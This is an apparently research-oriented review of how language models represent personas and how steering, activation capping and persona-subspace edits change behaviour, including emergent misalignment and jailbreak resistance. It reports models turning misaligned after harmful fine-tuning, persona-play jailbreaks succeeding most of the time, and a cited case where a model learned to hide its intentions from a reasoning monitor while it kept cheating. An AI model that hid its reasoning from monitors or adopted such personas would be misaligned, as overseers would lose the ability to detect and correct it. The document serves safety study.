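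Finding out what harmful training adds requires many training runs, because the effect may be small. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational framing. But the two effects had a correlation of 0.99 across groups of questions, and the difference between them was about 7% of what they shared. If the PR had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, the difference between one harmful run and one benign run would have a standard error of 7 points. Ten runs of each would reduce it to 2.2 points.

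Every run should use the same personas and cover all the layers. It should average responses separately over text that each model writes itself and over fixed text that all the models read, as in Nadaf's comparison of reckless and cautious speakers. If the PR rises only with the models' own text, the change is in what they write. Splitting the responses in half would show how much of any rise is noise.

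The collapse hypothesis predicts that harmful runs will end with a lower PR than benign ones on fixed text, even when the descriptions contain few topic words. If total variance also falls, the personas have moved closer together, but if it rises, they have become more polarised.

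## Editing experiments: changing behaviour along a few persona directions

A model's persona representations can vary along only a few dimensions without those dimensions affecting what the model writes. Showing an effect requires an intervention, usually steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream while the model generates its response. If the response changes as predicted, the vector's direction has a causal influence on behaviour. Counting such directions is harder, and few experiments address this.

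### What an edit can reveal about dimension

Suppose that a small push $\Delta h$ to the activations changes some measure of behaviour, such as the rate of harmful answers, by $w \cdot \Delta h$ for some fixed vector $w$. A push of size $\alpha$ along a unit vector $v$ then has the effect

$$\alpha\, w \cdot v = \alpha\,\|w\| \cos(w, v)$$

Steering along any $v$ at an acute angle to $w$ changes the behaviour to some extent. Ten orthogonal directions could each have a cosine of 0.32 with $w$, and all ten would work even though the behaviour depends on only one direction. The number of directions that work is therefore not a count of dimensions. Success with one direction doesn't show that personas are one-dimensional either, because each behaviour may have its own $w$.

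A direct test would use many personas and vary the number of directions. Let $P_k$ be the projection onto the first $k$ principal components of the role cloud, and $d_i$ the deviation of role $i$ from the average. One could steer a model that has no role instruction with

$$h' = h + \alpha\, P_k\, d_i$$

and have a grader judge whether it plays role $i$. If pushes of equal length worked as well with 8 components as with 200, about eight dimensions would be enough for behaviour. Most of the published experiments steer along one direction at a time, which can't give this answer.

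Chen and colleagues used one vector per trait in their work on persona vectors. According to Lu and colleagues, this work showed that the vectors can steer traits such as sycophancy and detect changes in behaviour caused by fine-tuning. It also proposed preventative steering, which pushes the model towards an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the training itself shifts the weights less in that direction. These methods could work equally well whether the traits together span five dimensions or fifty.

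### Single features that cause or suppress misalignment

Wang looked for directions behind emergent misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 2.1 million entries, called latents, for a middle layer of GPT-4o. The search had three steps:

1. Measure how active each latent is on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and keep the 1,000 whose activity rose most.
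2. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these latents, at every token.
3. Adjust the strength so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten latents that cause the most misalignment.

Adding any one of the ten latents made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The "toxic persona" latent had the strongest effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found both effects in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62% and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates.

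These results are strong evidence that steering along one direction can be enough to change broad behaviour. Wang cites them alongside earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Soligo and colleagues, as evidence that a low-dimensional subspace can account for changes such as toxicity or refusal. But the ten latents were steered one at a time, so by the argument above they could all act through the same $w$ or through ten different mechanisms.

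OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) hints that more than one mechanism is involved. It examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after bad-advice training. Adding back the latent with the largest drop reduced misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. This latent is most active on the marker that opens each assistant response, and the text that activates it resembles ChatGPT's usual explanatory tone. Subtracting it made answers more whimsical and abstract.

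Many of the other latents in this group could also restore alignment, but subtracting them from the original model caused little misalignment. The toxic latents could both cause misalignment and restore alignment. OpenAI infers that toxic features drive misalignment and assistant features protect against it.

A single mechanism could produce some of this asymmetry. Suppose misalignment follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, with the original model at 1% and the fine-tuned one at 70%. If a push lowers the fine-tuned model's rate from 70% to 10%, the reverse push would raise the original's only from 1% to 17%, because the curve is flat near zero. But a push strong enough to take the fine-tuned model from 70% to 1% would, when reversed, take the original from 1% to 70%. If reversing the strongest assistant latent can't raise the original's rate that far, one direction with a simple curve doesn't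 adequately explain the asymmetry.

### Steering along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues also steered along one direction, the Assistant Axis, but they had taken it from a map of many personas. They added multiples of it to the activations at every token in a middle layer, scaled to the typical length of the activations there.

The test of steering away from the Assistant used 50 roles that the models normally play while still identifying as an AI, such as *lawyer* and *debugger*. Each role had four system prompts, followed by questions such as "What is your name?" Steering made all three models more likely to abandon the Assistant identity. Qwen tended to invent a human life, with a birthplace and years of experience, while Gemma more often adopted nonhuman characters. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

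The test of steering towards the Assistant used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Each contained an instruction to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. The jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, while the same requests without a jailbreak produced harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Steering significantly reduced the harmful answers, mostly because the models redirected the conversation to something harmless. Refusals increased only slightly.

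Lu and colleagues also took the axis from the instruct versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer the base versions as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. Earlier work had found that base and instruct models have similar role vectors, and this experiment adds that the direction affects what a base model writes.

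### Activation capping

Constant steering pushes the model even when it is already behaving like the Assistant. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the activation falls below a threshold $\tau$ on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1 as the formula requires, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's position along it. With $\tau = 5$, an activation at position 3 moves to 5, and one at position 7 stays at 7. The formula does not restrict movement in any other direction.

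Capping had a useful effect only when it covered several layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The threshold was the 25th percentile of positions along the axis in a large set of role-play and ordinary responses, which is reportedly roughly the Assistant's own average. Since the Assistant lies near one end of the axis, this makes sense only if percentiles were counted from that end. The cap would then alter around three-quarters of those responses, so it is stricter than "25th percentile" suggests.

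Capping reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Performance did not fall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved it slightly. There are two reasons to expect a smaller benefit elsewhere. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by their results on these same kinds of tests, and they summed the changes on the four benchmarks when choosing, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. Even after a 60% reduction, about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks would still work.

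Capping also helped in conversations without a jailbreak. In simulated chats of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant persona while they discussed code or edited text, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's growing belief that they had discovered a new kind of mind, even after the user mentioned worried relatives. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping on, Qwen hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. The replay can't show how the user would have responded to the more cautious answers.

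### Is one axis enough?

Another experiment by Lu and colleagues gives some idea of how much the Assistant Axis leaves out. They had a model play one of the 275 roles while answering a harmless question, then made a harmful request. The model's position on the axis in its first answer correlated with how often it complied at 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance.

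Roles at similar distances from the Assistant could behave quite differently. For example, *demon* led to more harmful answers than *angel*. Something other than position on the axis must explain this difference. It may be a second direction that separates good characters from bad ones, or the role instruction, which was still in the conversation when the harmful request arrived.

Lu and colleagues also compared the axis with the first principal component of the role cloud and found it equally effective for their interventions. The two directions can be almost 45 degrees apart at the middle layer, so different directions can produce similar effects. However, this comparison doesn't show how editing along one direction compares with editing along several. They acknowledge that their interpretations of the other components need support from steering experiments. Until someone runs those, there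 is causal evidence mainly for the first of the 4 to 19 components that describe the role cloud.

### Five traits in a shared subspace

Bhandari and colleagues built several directions into their method by projecting each of their Big Five trait vectors $d$ onto the leading components of the set before steering:

$$\tilde d = U_k U_k^{\top} d$$

where the columns of $U_k$ are the first $k$ components. They then rescaled the result to unit length and added it at two layers. One was a fixed layer for each trait, which they had chosen in advance because small pushes there had the largest effect on the next token. The other was whichever layer responded most to the current prompt. The fixed layer received 80% of the weight.

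GPT-based graders scored the answers from 1 to 5 on the trait and on fluency. The gap below is the difference in trait score between steering up and steering down, averaged over the five traits.

| Model | Average gap | Lowest fluency, steered | Lowest fluency, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.64 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 2.30 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.52 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
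| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.40 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.80 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

Nearly all the edits moved the trait in the intended direction, but in Qwen, steering towards high agreeableness lowered the score from 3.9 to 3.7. Bhandari and colleagues describe fluency as stable, but it dropped noticeably for some traits in every model. The lowest scores in the table don't show this for Qwen, where steering towards high openness lowered fluency from 5.0 to 4.3.

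The effect on general ability is less clear. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, changed by between −2.2 and +0.5 percentage points from a baseline of 69.3%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult reasoning questions, it changed by between −6 and +2 points. The paper reports using 500 ARC questions, but all eleven accuracies are even whole percentages, as they would be with 50 questions. With 50, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 5 points, too large to distinguish a loss of 6 points from chance. These tests also used a steering strength of 4, the lowest used in the trait experiments, which ranged from 4 to 12.

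These results show that the projected vectors work, but they are weak evidence that personality is low-dimensional. If the projection keeps 95% of a vector's squared length, the new vector has a cosine of 0.97 with the old one, so the two should steer almost identically. Each edit also still pushes along one direction, because a vector projected onto a three-dimensional subspace is still a single vector. The paper's ablation compares ways of choosing layers, and using both layers works better than using either alone. A test of the low-rank claim would instead hold the layers fixed, compare values of $k$ from 1 to 5, and ideally start from far more than five traits.

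### Removing a persona one direction at a time

Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, edit many directions at once. They worked with six personas, including an assistant that uses emoji, one that writes only in capitals and one that is frustrated. For each, they recorded average activations over 350 mathematics prompts with the persona instruction and without it, then repeated three steps:

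1. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its weights form a vector $w$.
2. Remove that direction from every activation with the projection $I - ww^{\top}/\|w\|^2$.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and stop when its accuracy falls to chance.

At layer 20, this took 18 to 23 directions per persona in Llama 3 8B and 26 to 36 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The removed directions form a persona subspace, which splits each activation into a persona part and a content part. During generation, the method rescales the persona part:

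$$\tilde h = h_{\text{content}} + \beta\, h_{\text{persona}}$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ changes nothing, $\beta = 2$ doubles the persona part, $\beta = 0$ removes it and negative values reverse it.

A count of twenty or more directions for something as simple as using emoji is compatible with the small dimensions of persona clouds, because the two numbers measure different things. A persona cloud contains one point for each of many personas. The classifiers here compare many prompts with and without one persona, so their count could be 22 for each persona even if all six persona averages lay on a line.

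The count also depends heavily on the procedure. If the average activation is the same in both groups, every linear score has the same average in both groups as well. Removing one direction, the difference between the two averages, is enough to achieve this. The classifiers pick other directions, because they also take account of how the activations vary within each group, and so they remove the mean difference only gradually. Malik and ElSherief measured how much of it the emoji subspace contained as directions were added:

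| Directions removed | Share of the mean difference's squared length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 22 | 90% |

So the procedure needed 22 directions to capture 90% of one vector. The later directions may still contain other information about emoji, but counting them doesn't estimate the persona's dimension.

Removal was also incomplete. In Llama 3 8B, linear classifiers identified the persona from the content part with only 49% to 55% accuracy, where 50% is chance, but two types of nonlinear classifier reached 63% to 79%. Some information about the persona therefore remains in a form that linear classifiers cannot detect. This could happen if, for example, activations with the persona have the same average as those without it but vary more. These results do not show whether the model uses this information.

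Malik and ElSherief's emoji experiment comes closest to comparing the effects of one, a few and many directions on generated text. They rescaled only the first $k$ directions and counted the emoji in answers to 100 general instructions. The average rose from 9.5 with one direction to 13.5 with the full subspace of 22, so the first direction alone gave 70% of the final count. Classifiers trained to recognise the content did worse as more directions were included, so the later directions probably mix persona with content.

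The extra emoji may come from a larger edit rather than from the extra persona dimensions. A larger subspace contains a larger part of each activation, so rescaling it changes the activation more. Comparing subspaces at a matched size of change and adding 21 random directions to the first subspace as a control would separate the two explanations.

The method also had larger effects than several single-direction methods in most comparisons, even after adjusting for the size of the edit. For emoji in Llama 3 8B, it changed the persona score by −54% and +71%, compared with −17% and +30% from adding or subtracting the mean difference. But the mean difference was better at suppressing capitals (−22% versus −15%) and Chinese-language answers (−51% versus −44%). Malik and ElSherief attribute their method's advantage to the type of edit. Rescaling has a greater effect when the persona is already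 strong, whereas adding a vector pushes by the same amount regardless. The methods therefore differ in both the number of directions and the type of edit. Rescaling the activations along the mean difference alone would isolate the effect of the number of directions.

Another problem, which cosine similarity shares, is that the formula does not subtract a mean before rescaling the activation. It therefore also rescales any part of the shared mean that lies in the persona subspace, so $\beta = 0$ moves the activation to zero along those directions instead of to its usual value without the persona. Rescaling deviations from the neutral average would avoid this.

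The tests of content are not very demanding. For emoji, scores on the mathematics questions stayed between 0.26 and 0.30 out of 1 as the persona score rose from 0.19 to 0.54. Answers were limited to 150 tokens and accuracy was already low before the edit, so it had little room to fall.

### Detecting deception and sycophancy from three components

A low-dimensional persona space could also help detect bad behaviour. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, often fail on data unlike their training set because they have learned accidental features of that set. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* tests whether probes transfer better when they can use only a few persona components.

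For deception, the study compared eight deceptive personas, such as *spin doctor*, with seven honest ones, such as *whistleblower*. For sycophancy, it compared five flattering personas with five critical ones. It computed role vectors for each set at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B and ran PCA. The first component separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones, and the default Assistant was close to the harmless group. This separation is unsurprising because the personas were chosen as opposites.

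The main experiment used five datasets per behaviour, each with 84 to 599 training examples. A probe was trained on each dataset and tested on the others, once with the full activations and once with only their positions on the first three persona components. The three-component probes transferred better for most pairs of datasets, particularly where the full-activation probes did badly. They sometimes did worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic personas into one set of components also improved transfer between the two behaviours.

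This compares a few dimensions with thousands, so it comes closer to testing the dimension claim than most of the steering experiments do. But it measures how well a probe predicts deception, and a direction that predicts deception need not cause it. The gain could also come from having fewer features. Llama 3.2 3B's activations have 3,072 coordinates, and with that many a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 599 examples perfectly, including accidental patterns. A probe with three features is far less able to fit such patterns, whichever three they are.

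The study therefore used random subspaces and components computed from the datasets' own activations as controls. If persona components clearly beat both, they contain useful information about harmful behaviour in general. The paper's description of its results emphasises the gain over full activations, which doesn't establish this on its own.

It is also unclear how many components produced the gains. The text describes three, but the captions of the main plots attribute the improvement to the first component for deception and to the third for sycophancy, and describe the random controls as one-dimensional. The number of components matters because the study scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a harmful example gets a higher score than a harmless one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With a single feature, training only determines which end counts as harmful, so every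 training set that leads to the same choice gives the same AUROC on a given test set. Better transfer would then mean that the component is a good detector, and that the probe learned almost nothing from its training data. Running the same pairs with 1, 3, 10 and all persona components, alongside random subspaces of each size, would show whether the second and third components add anything.

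## What a low dimension does and does not imply for editing

If a model's personas vary along only five or ten directions, several conclusions about editing have some truth in them, but most need evidence that a dimension estimate can't provide. Five or ten controls might be enough, changing one trait might change others, and holding those few coordinates constant might keep the model's character constant. If the persona cloud is also curved, pushing in a straight line might move the activations into regions they never normally occupy.

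### Do few dimensions mean few controls?

This inference works for traits that vary mainly along the leading components. The Assistant Axis, for example, lies fairly close to the first component of the role cloud, and steering along it changes a lot of behaviour. The inference can fail for other traits, because variance measures how much personas vary along a direction, not how strongly the model responds to steering along it.

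Suppose again that a small push $\Delta h$ changes some behaviour by $w \cdot \Delta h$. If component $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$ and $w_i$ is the sensitivity along it, the variance of the behaviour across personas is

$$\sum_i w_i^2\,\lambda_i$$

A component with variance 100 and sensitivity 0.1 contributes 1 to this sum. A component with variance 0.01 and sensitivity 10 also contributes 1, although it has almost no effect on the participation ratio (PR).

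In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) tested the effect of removing a model's low-variance directions. In the small model GPT-2, 8 of the 768 directions held about 95% of the variance in activations for ordinary text. Keeping only those 8 in the middle of the network raised perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions, with 99.9% of the variance, still raised it to 145, so the remaining 0.1% matters a great deal for predicting text.

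Salfati's other evidence is weaker. In Mistral 7B, the 128 directions with the most variance overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that best predicted the final layer's output. Two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3%, and his method for finding predictive directions first rescales all directions to equal variance, so high variance gives a direction no advantage. Ordinary activations also carry grammar and subject matter, much of which averages out of a role vector, so the small components of a persona cloud may matter less than those of ordinary text.

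In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character five trait scores and a description. They then recorded activations while the model answered other questions under each description, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score.

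The directions of highest variance were almost at right angles to these regression directions and failed to steer the model. The best regression vector for extraversion did steer it in a forced-choice test, where the model had to pick the five statements out of ten that suited it. As the steering strength increased, its choices moved steadily from introverted statements to extraverted ones.

This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' result, also in Llama 3.3 70B, that the first role component steers about as well as the Assistant Axis. But the high-variance directions in the two studies may be different things. If Frising and Balcells did not subtract the mean before computing their directions, the leading one would mostly be the shared mean. That would also explain why they found similar high-variance directions for every trait.

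The size of a difference in activations is also a poor guide to how well steering will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured the gap between average activations with and without each of 50 behaviours, and found no meaningful relationship between the size of this gap and how well steering produced the behaviour.

A defender of the inference could reply that low-variance directions seem to have large effects only because pushes of the same length can differ greatly in standard deviations. A push of length 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation along a direction where the standard deviation across personas is 10, but ten standard deviations along one where it is 0.1. The second push could change behaviour simply by making the model's text incoherent. An experiment that compares components should therefore match the pushes by length in one test and by standard deviations in another,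 and check that the text remains coherent.

### Do few dimensions mean coupled traits?

When many trait vectors lie in few dimensions, they must overlap on average. For $n$ trait vectors of equal length, the PR determines the average squared cosine between them. Geng and colleagues' 385 traits have a PR of about 5, so the typical cosine is about 0.45 in magnitude, though any particular pair can still be at right angles.

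Take two trait vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6. A step of 1 along $a$ also moves the activation by 0.6 along $b$. Residualising removes the overlap:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot b)\,b, \qquad \|a'\| = \sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$$

Pushing along $a'$ leaves the position along $b$ unchanged, but moving by 1 along $a$ now takes a push of length 1.25 instead of 1. With a cosine of 0.87, it would take a push of length about 2.

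Making the two vectors orthogonal to each other is a different operation, and it doesn't fully decouple the original traits:

| Direction of a push of length 1 | Movement along $a$ | Movement along $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original $a$ | 1 | 0.6 |
| $a$ after rotating both vectors equally until they are orthogonal | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| $a$ after removing its overlap with $b$ | 0.8 | 0 |

The relevant cosine here is between the two difference vectors, with no further centring. For role vectors, the differences are better measured from the Assistant, since a model usually starts there. The raw cosine mostly reflects the shared mean, and the usual centred cosine describes movement away from the average role. Suppose two roles are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), so that their average is (0, 0), and the Assistant is at (3, 0). The roles have a centred cosine of −1, but the steps from the Assistant to each of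 them have a cosine of 0.8, so steering the Assistant towards one role also takes it most of the way towards the other.

Even the right cosine predicts only movement in activation space. The change in behaviour depends on the directions that later layers respond to, which may differ from the trait vectors. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a cosine of 0.60 between their vectors for *nervous* and *careless*, but steering towards nervousness changed carelessness by only 18% of the main effect. Conversely, *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that steering one trait affected others even though no two of its five vectors had a cosine above 0.086.

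#### Three parts of empathy

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*. They split empathy into emotional reaction (expressing warmth or concern), interpretation (showing understanding of the person's situation) and exploration (asking about it). They built a trait vector for each part from 100 responses that had it and 100 that lacked it. They steered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a classifier scored the answers from 0 to 2 on each part.

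At layer 15, the vectors for emotional reaction and exploration were nearly at right angles, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.13. The interpretation vector had cosines of −0.25 to −0.32 with emotional reaction and −0.45 to −0.53 with exploration. Ha and colleagues conclude that the signs of these cosines predict the direction of side effects involving interpretation, but not their size.

Even the direction of the effect was not fully reliable. Steering towards exploration lowered interpretation in all three models, as expected, but steering towards interpretation slightly raised exploration in two of them. In Llama, steering towards exploration lowered interpretation by only 0.06 but emotional reaction by 0.225, although the exploration and emotional reaction vectors were nearly orthogonal. Ha and colleagues suggest that the extra questions replace warm words.

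They then residualised each vector against the other two and restored its original length before steering Llama again:

| Part of empathy | Length kept before rescaling | Original effect | Effect after residualising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | 95% | +0.080 | +0.105 |
| Exploration | 89% | +0.570 | +0.480 |
| Interpretation | 86% | +0.320 | +0.160 |

Only the drop for interpretation is clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. It is also much larger than the 14% loss in length would suggest, so the removed part seems to have produced much of the steering effect.

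The cosines with interpretation also changed sign; its cosine with exploration, for example, went from −0.45 to +0.45. Ha and colleagues attribute this to the components the vectors share, but the procedure alone guarantees a flip for two vectors, because removing each one's overlap with the other changes their cosine from $c$ to exactly $-c$. The formula for three vectors is longer, but it reproduces all the new cosines in Llama from the original ones, so the flip adds no new information about the model.

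Some of the overlap came from the choice of examples. When Ha and colleagues balanced the two sets of responses to differ only in the target part, the cosine between exploration and interpretation weakened from −0.41 to −0.14 in Llama, and the vectors still steered their targets. Balancing the examples is probably a better first step than residualising, because it removes accidental overlap without removing overlap that the model uses.

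#### Attempts to separate personality traits

Researchers disagree about how separate the Big Five are. Feng and colleagues describe their personality vectors as approximately orthogonal, despite the cosine of 0.60 reported above. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim examined whether the five traits can be controlled independently. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites their work as evidence that the directions depend on one another, and avoids assuming independence by extracting a direction for each combination of traits directly.

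Frising and Balcells found little overlap between their five regression directions, but noise could have lowered the measured overlap. If half of each vector's squared length is independent noise, a true cosine of 0.6 will appear as 0.3. Their forced-choice test measured only extraversion, so it doesn't show whether steering one trait changed the others.

In the earlier Big Five experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, forcing the vectors to be strictly orthogonal reduced their overlap but substantially weakened steering. The researchers suggest that some traits share structure that the model needs to write coherent text. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports less interference between traits when each trait's vector is instead trained with the earlier edits already in place.

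*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) steered pairs of correlated traits, such as desires for power and wealth, and measured how much the result for one trait varied with the strength of the other. The average variation fell from 0.142 with the baseline to 0.084 with the orthogonal, parametrised method. Without orthogonality, the parametrised method reached 0.091, so orthogonality contributed little.

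### Does curvature make straight pushes go wrong?

On a curved surface, a straight push eventually leaves the region where activations normally lie. If the surface bends like a circle of radius $\rho$, a step of length $s$ along the tangent ends at a distance of

$$\sqrt{\rho^2 + s^2} - \rho \;\approx\; \frac{s^2}{2\rho}$$

from it. A step a tenth as long as the radius misses by only 0.5% of the radius, but a step as long as the radius misses by 41%. Curvature is therefore mainly a problem for strong steering.

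Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven possible answers form a loop. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through these averages, then replaced the model's activation with points along either the curve or a straight line between two days.

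Following the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the predicted answer through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Following the straight line made it jump between non-neighbouring days. The geometry suggests this result, because if the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of that line would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, far from the activations for any day.

They also measured how far the model's answer probabilities strayed from those it gives without intervention. Lower numbers are more natural:

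| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Searching instead for activations that would produce a natural sequence of answers gave a path that followed the curve more closely than a straight line did. So the curve seems to matter for behaviour, at least for concepts with a simple order.

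Two other studies also found that curved steering worked better than straight steering. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model's predictions between different number distributions, and straight steering took them further from the target distribution than steering along the fitted curve did. *Curveball Steering* (2026) used artificial point clouds with adjustable curvature. Straight steering deteriorated sharply above a certain curvature, while the paper's curved method stayed stable, though the paper compared the two in the coordinates that the curved method uses.

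Results for weekdays may not carry over to characters. Weekdays have a known order and one coordinate, so seven averages are enough to draw the curve. A few hundred roles in ten dimensions are so far apart that many different surfaces could fit them. Steering also tends to push a model beyond its usual personas instead of moving it between two of them, and a strong enough push will take it outside the cloud of personas even if that cloud is perfectly flat. Incoherent text after strong steering is therefore not evidence of curvature.

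Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, offer another explanation for incoherence. They argue that the residual stream mixes information from many parts of the network, so a persona vector taken from it includes noise that steering amplifies. They traced six personas, such as *evil* and *humorous*, to three attention heads (parallel units that bring in information from other tokens) in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B and three in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

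The comparison used the average trait score each method could reach while a grader still rated coherence at 80 or more out of 100. Steering only the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. It scored 60.7 for making Qwen humorous, compared with 17.8 for steering at the usual point in the residual stream. In Llama, it came second at making the model evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts.

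This edit also moves the residual stream in a straight line. The model multiplies a head's output by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the stream, so adding a constant vector to three heads amounts to adding another constant vector to the stream. Izawa and colleagues therefore found better directions for straight-line steering. Their results suggest that a poorly chosen direction can cause much of the incoherence one might otherwise attribute to curvature.

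They also found that MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Stable benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that an edit is harmless.

### Does fixing a few coordinates fix the character?

Some alignment researchers hope that a model's character has far fewer dimensions than its trillions of parameters, perhaps about a thousand. They reason that human text links behaviours, as emergent misalignment suggests, and that a model learns these links when it learns to predict text. If a thousand coordinates described all the important links, developers could study them and try to choose a safe combination instead of specifying every behaviour separately.

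The same researchers worry that bad behaviour could move into directions nobody measures. Write $U_k$ for the directions that developers control and split the sensitivity of some harmful behaviour into a part inside them and a part outside:

$$w \cdot \Delta h = w_{\text{in}} \cdot \Delta h_{\text{in}} + w_{\text{out}} \cdot \Delta h_{\text{out}}$$

Controlling the first term does not constrain the second. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and 90% of its squared length lies inside the controlled subspace. Then $w_{\text{out}}$ has length 0.32, and a movement of 3.2 outside the subspace can cancel a reduction of 1 in the harmful behaviour. If further training still rewards that behaviour, it can restore the behaviour through such movement.

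This risk is greater when training a model than when steering a finished one, whose weights no longer change. In a related case, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a model during training when a monitor spotted bad intentions in its written reasoning could teach it to hide those intentions while it continued to cheat. One precaution is to keep some measurements out of training so that they remain useful for detecting problems.

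Experiments show that controlling a few coordinates is not enough to control a persona. Ha and colleagues gave models prompts such as "You are a cynical person", which lowered emotional reaction by 0.55 in Llama. Only about 3% of the squared shift in activations from such prompts lay in the space spanned by the three empathy vectors. Chance would give 0.1% or less, but controlling those three coordinates would still leave most of the persona's effect on the activations in place. In Frising and Balcells' forced-choice test, adding a description of an extraverted character to the prompt completely overrode the steering.

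These results don't refute the hope for a thousand dimensions, because three or five controls are far fewer than a thousand. The low PRs of existing persona clouds don't support it either, because a cloud of 275 roles can't span more than 274 dimensions. By the sample-size formula, measuring a true PR of 1,000 to within about 10% would take about 10,000 personas. The hope also concerns links between behaviours, so a test would need to show that the chosen coordinates predict behaviours that weren't used to choose them.

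Whether persona representations stay low-dimensional in larger models is an open question. Lu and colleagues found that component counts for roles rose with model size, but they compared only three models, too few to show that size was the cause. Izawa and colleagues found persona-related heads spread over several layers in two larger models. They suggest that size may be the reason, but the architectures also differed. A cleaner test would measure the same large set of personas in one model family at several sizes, then check at each size how many directions an edit needs to reproduce a persona's behaviour.
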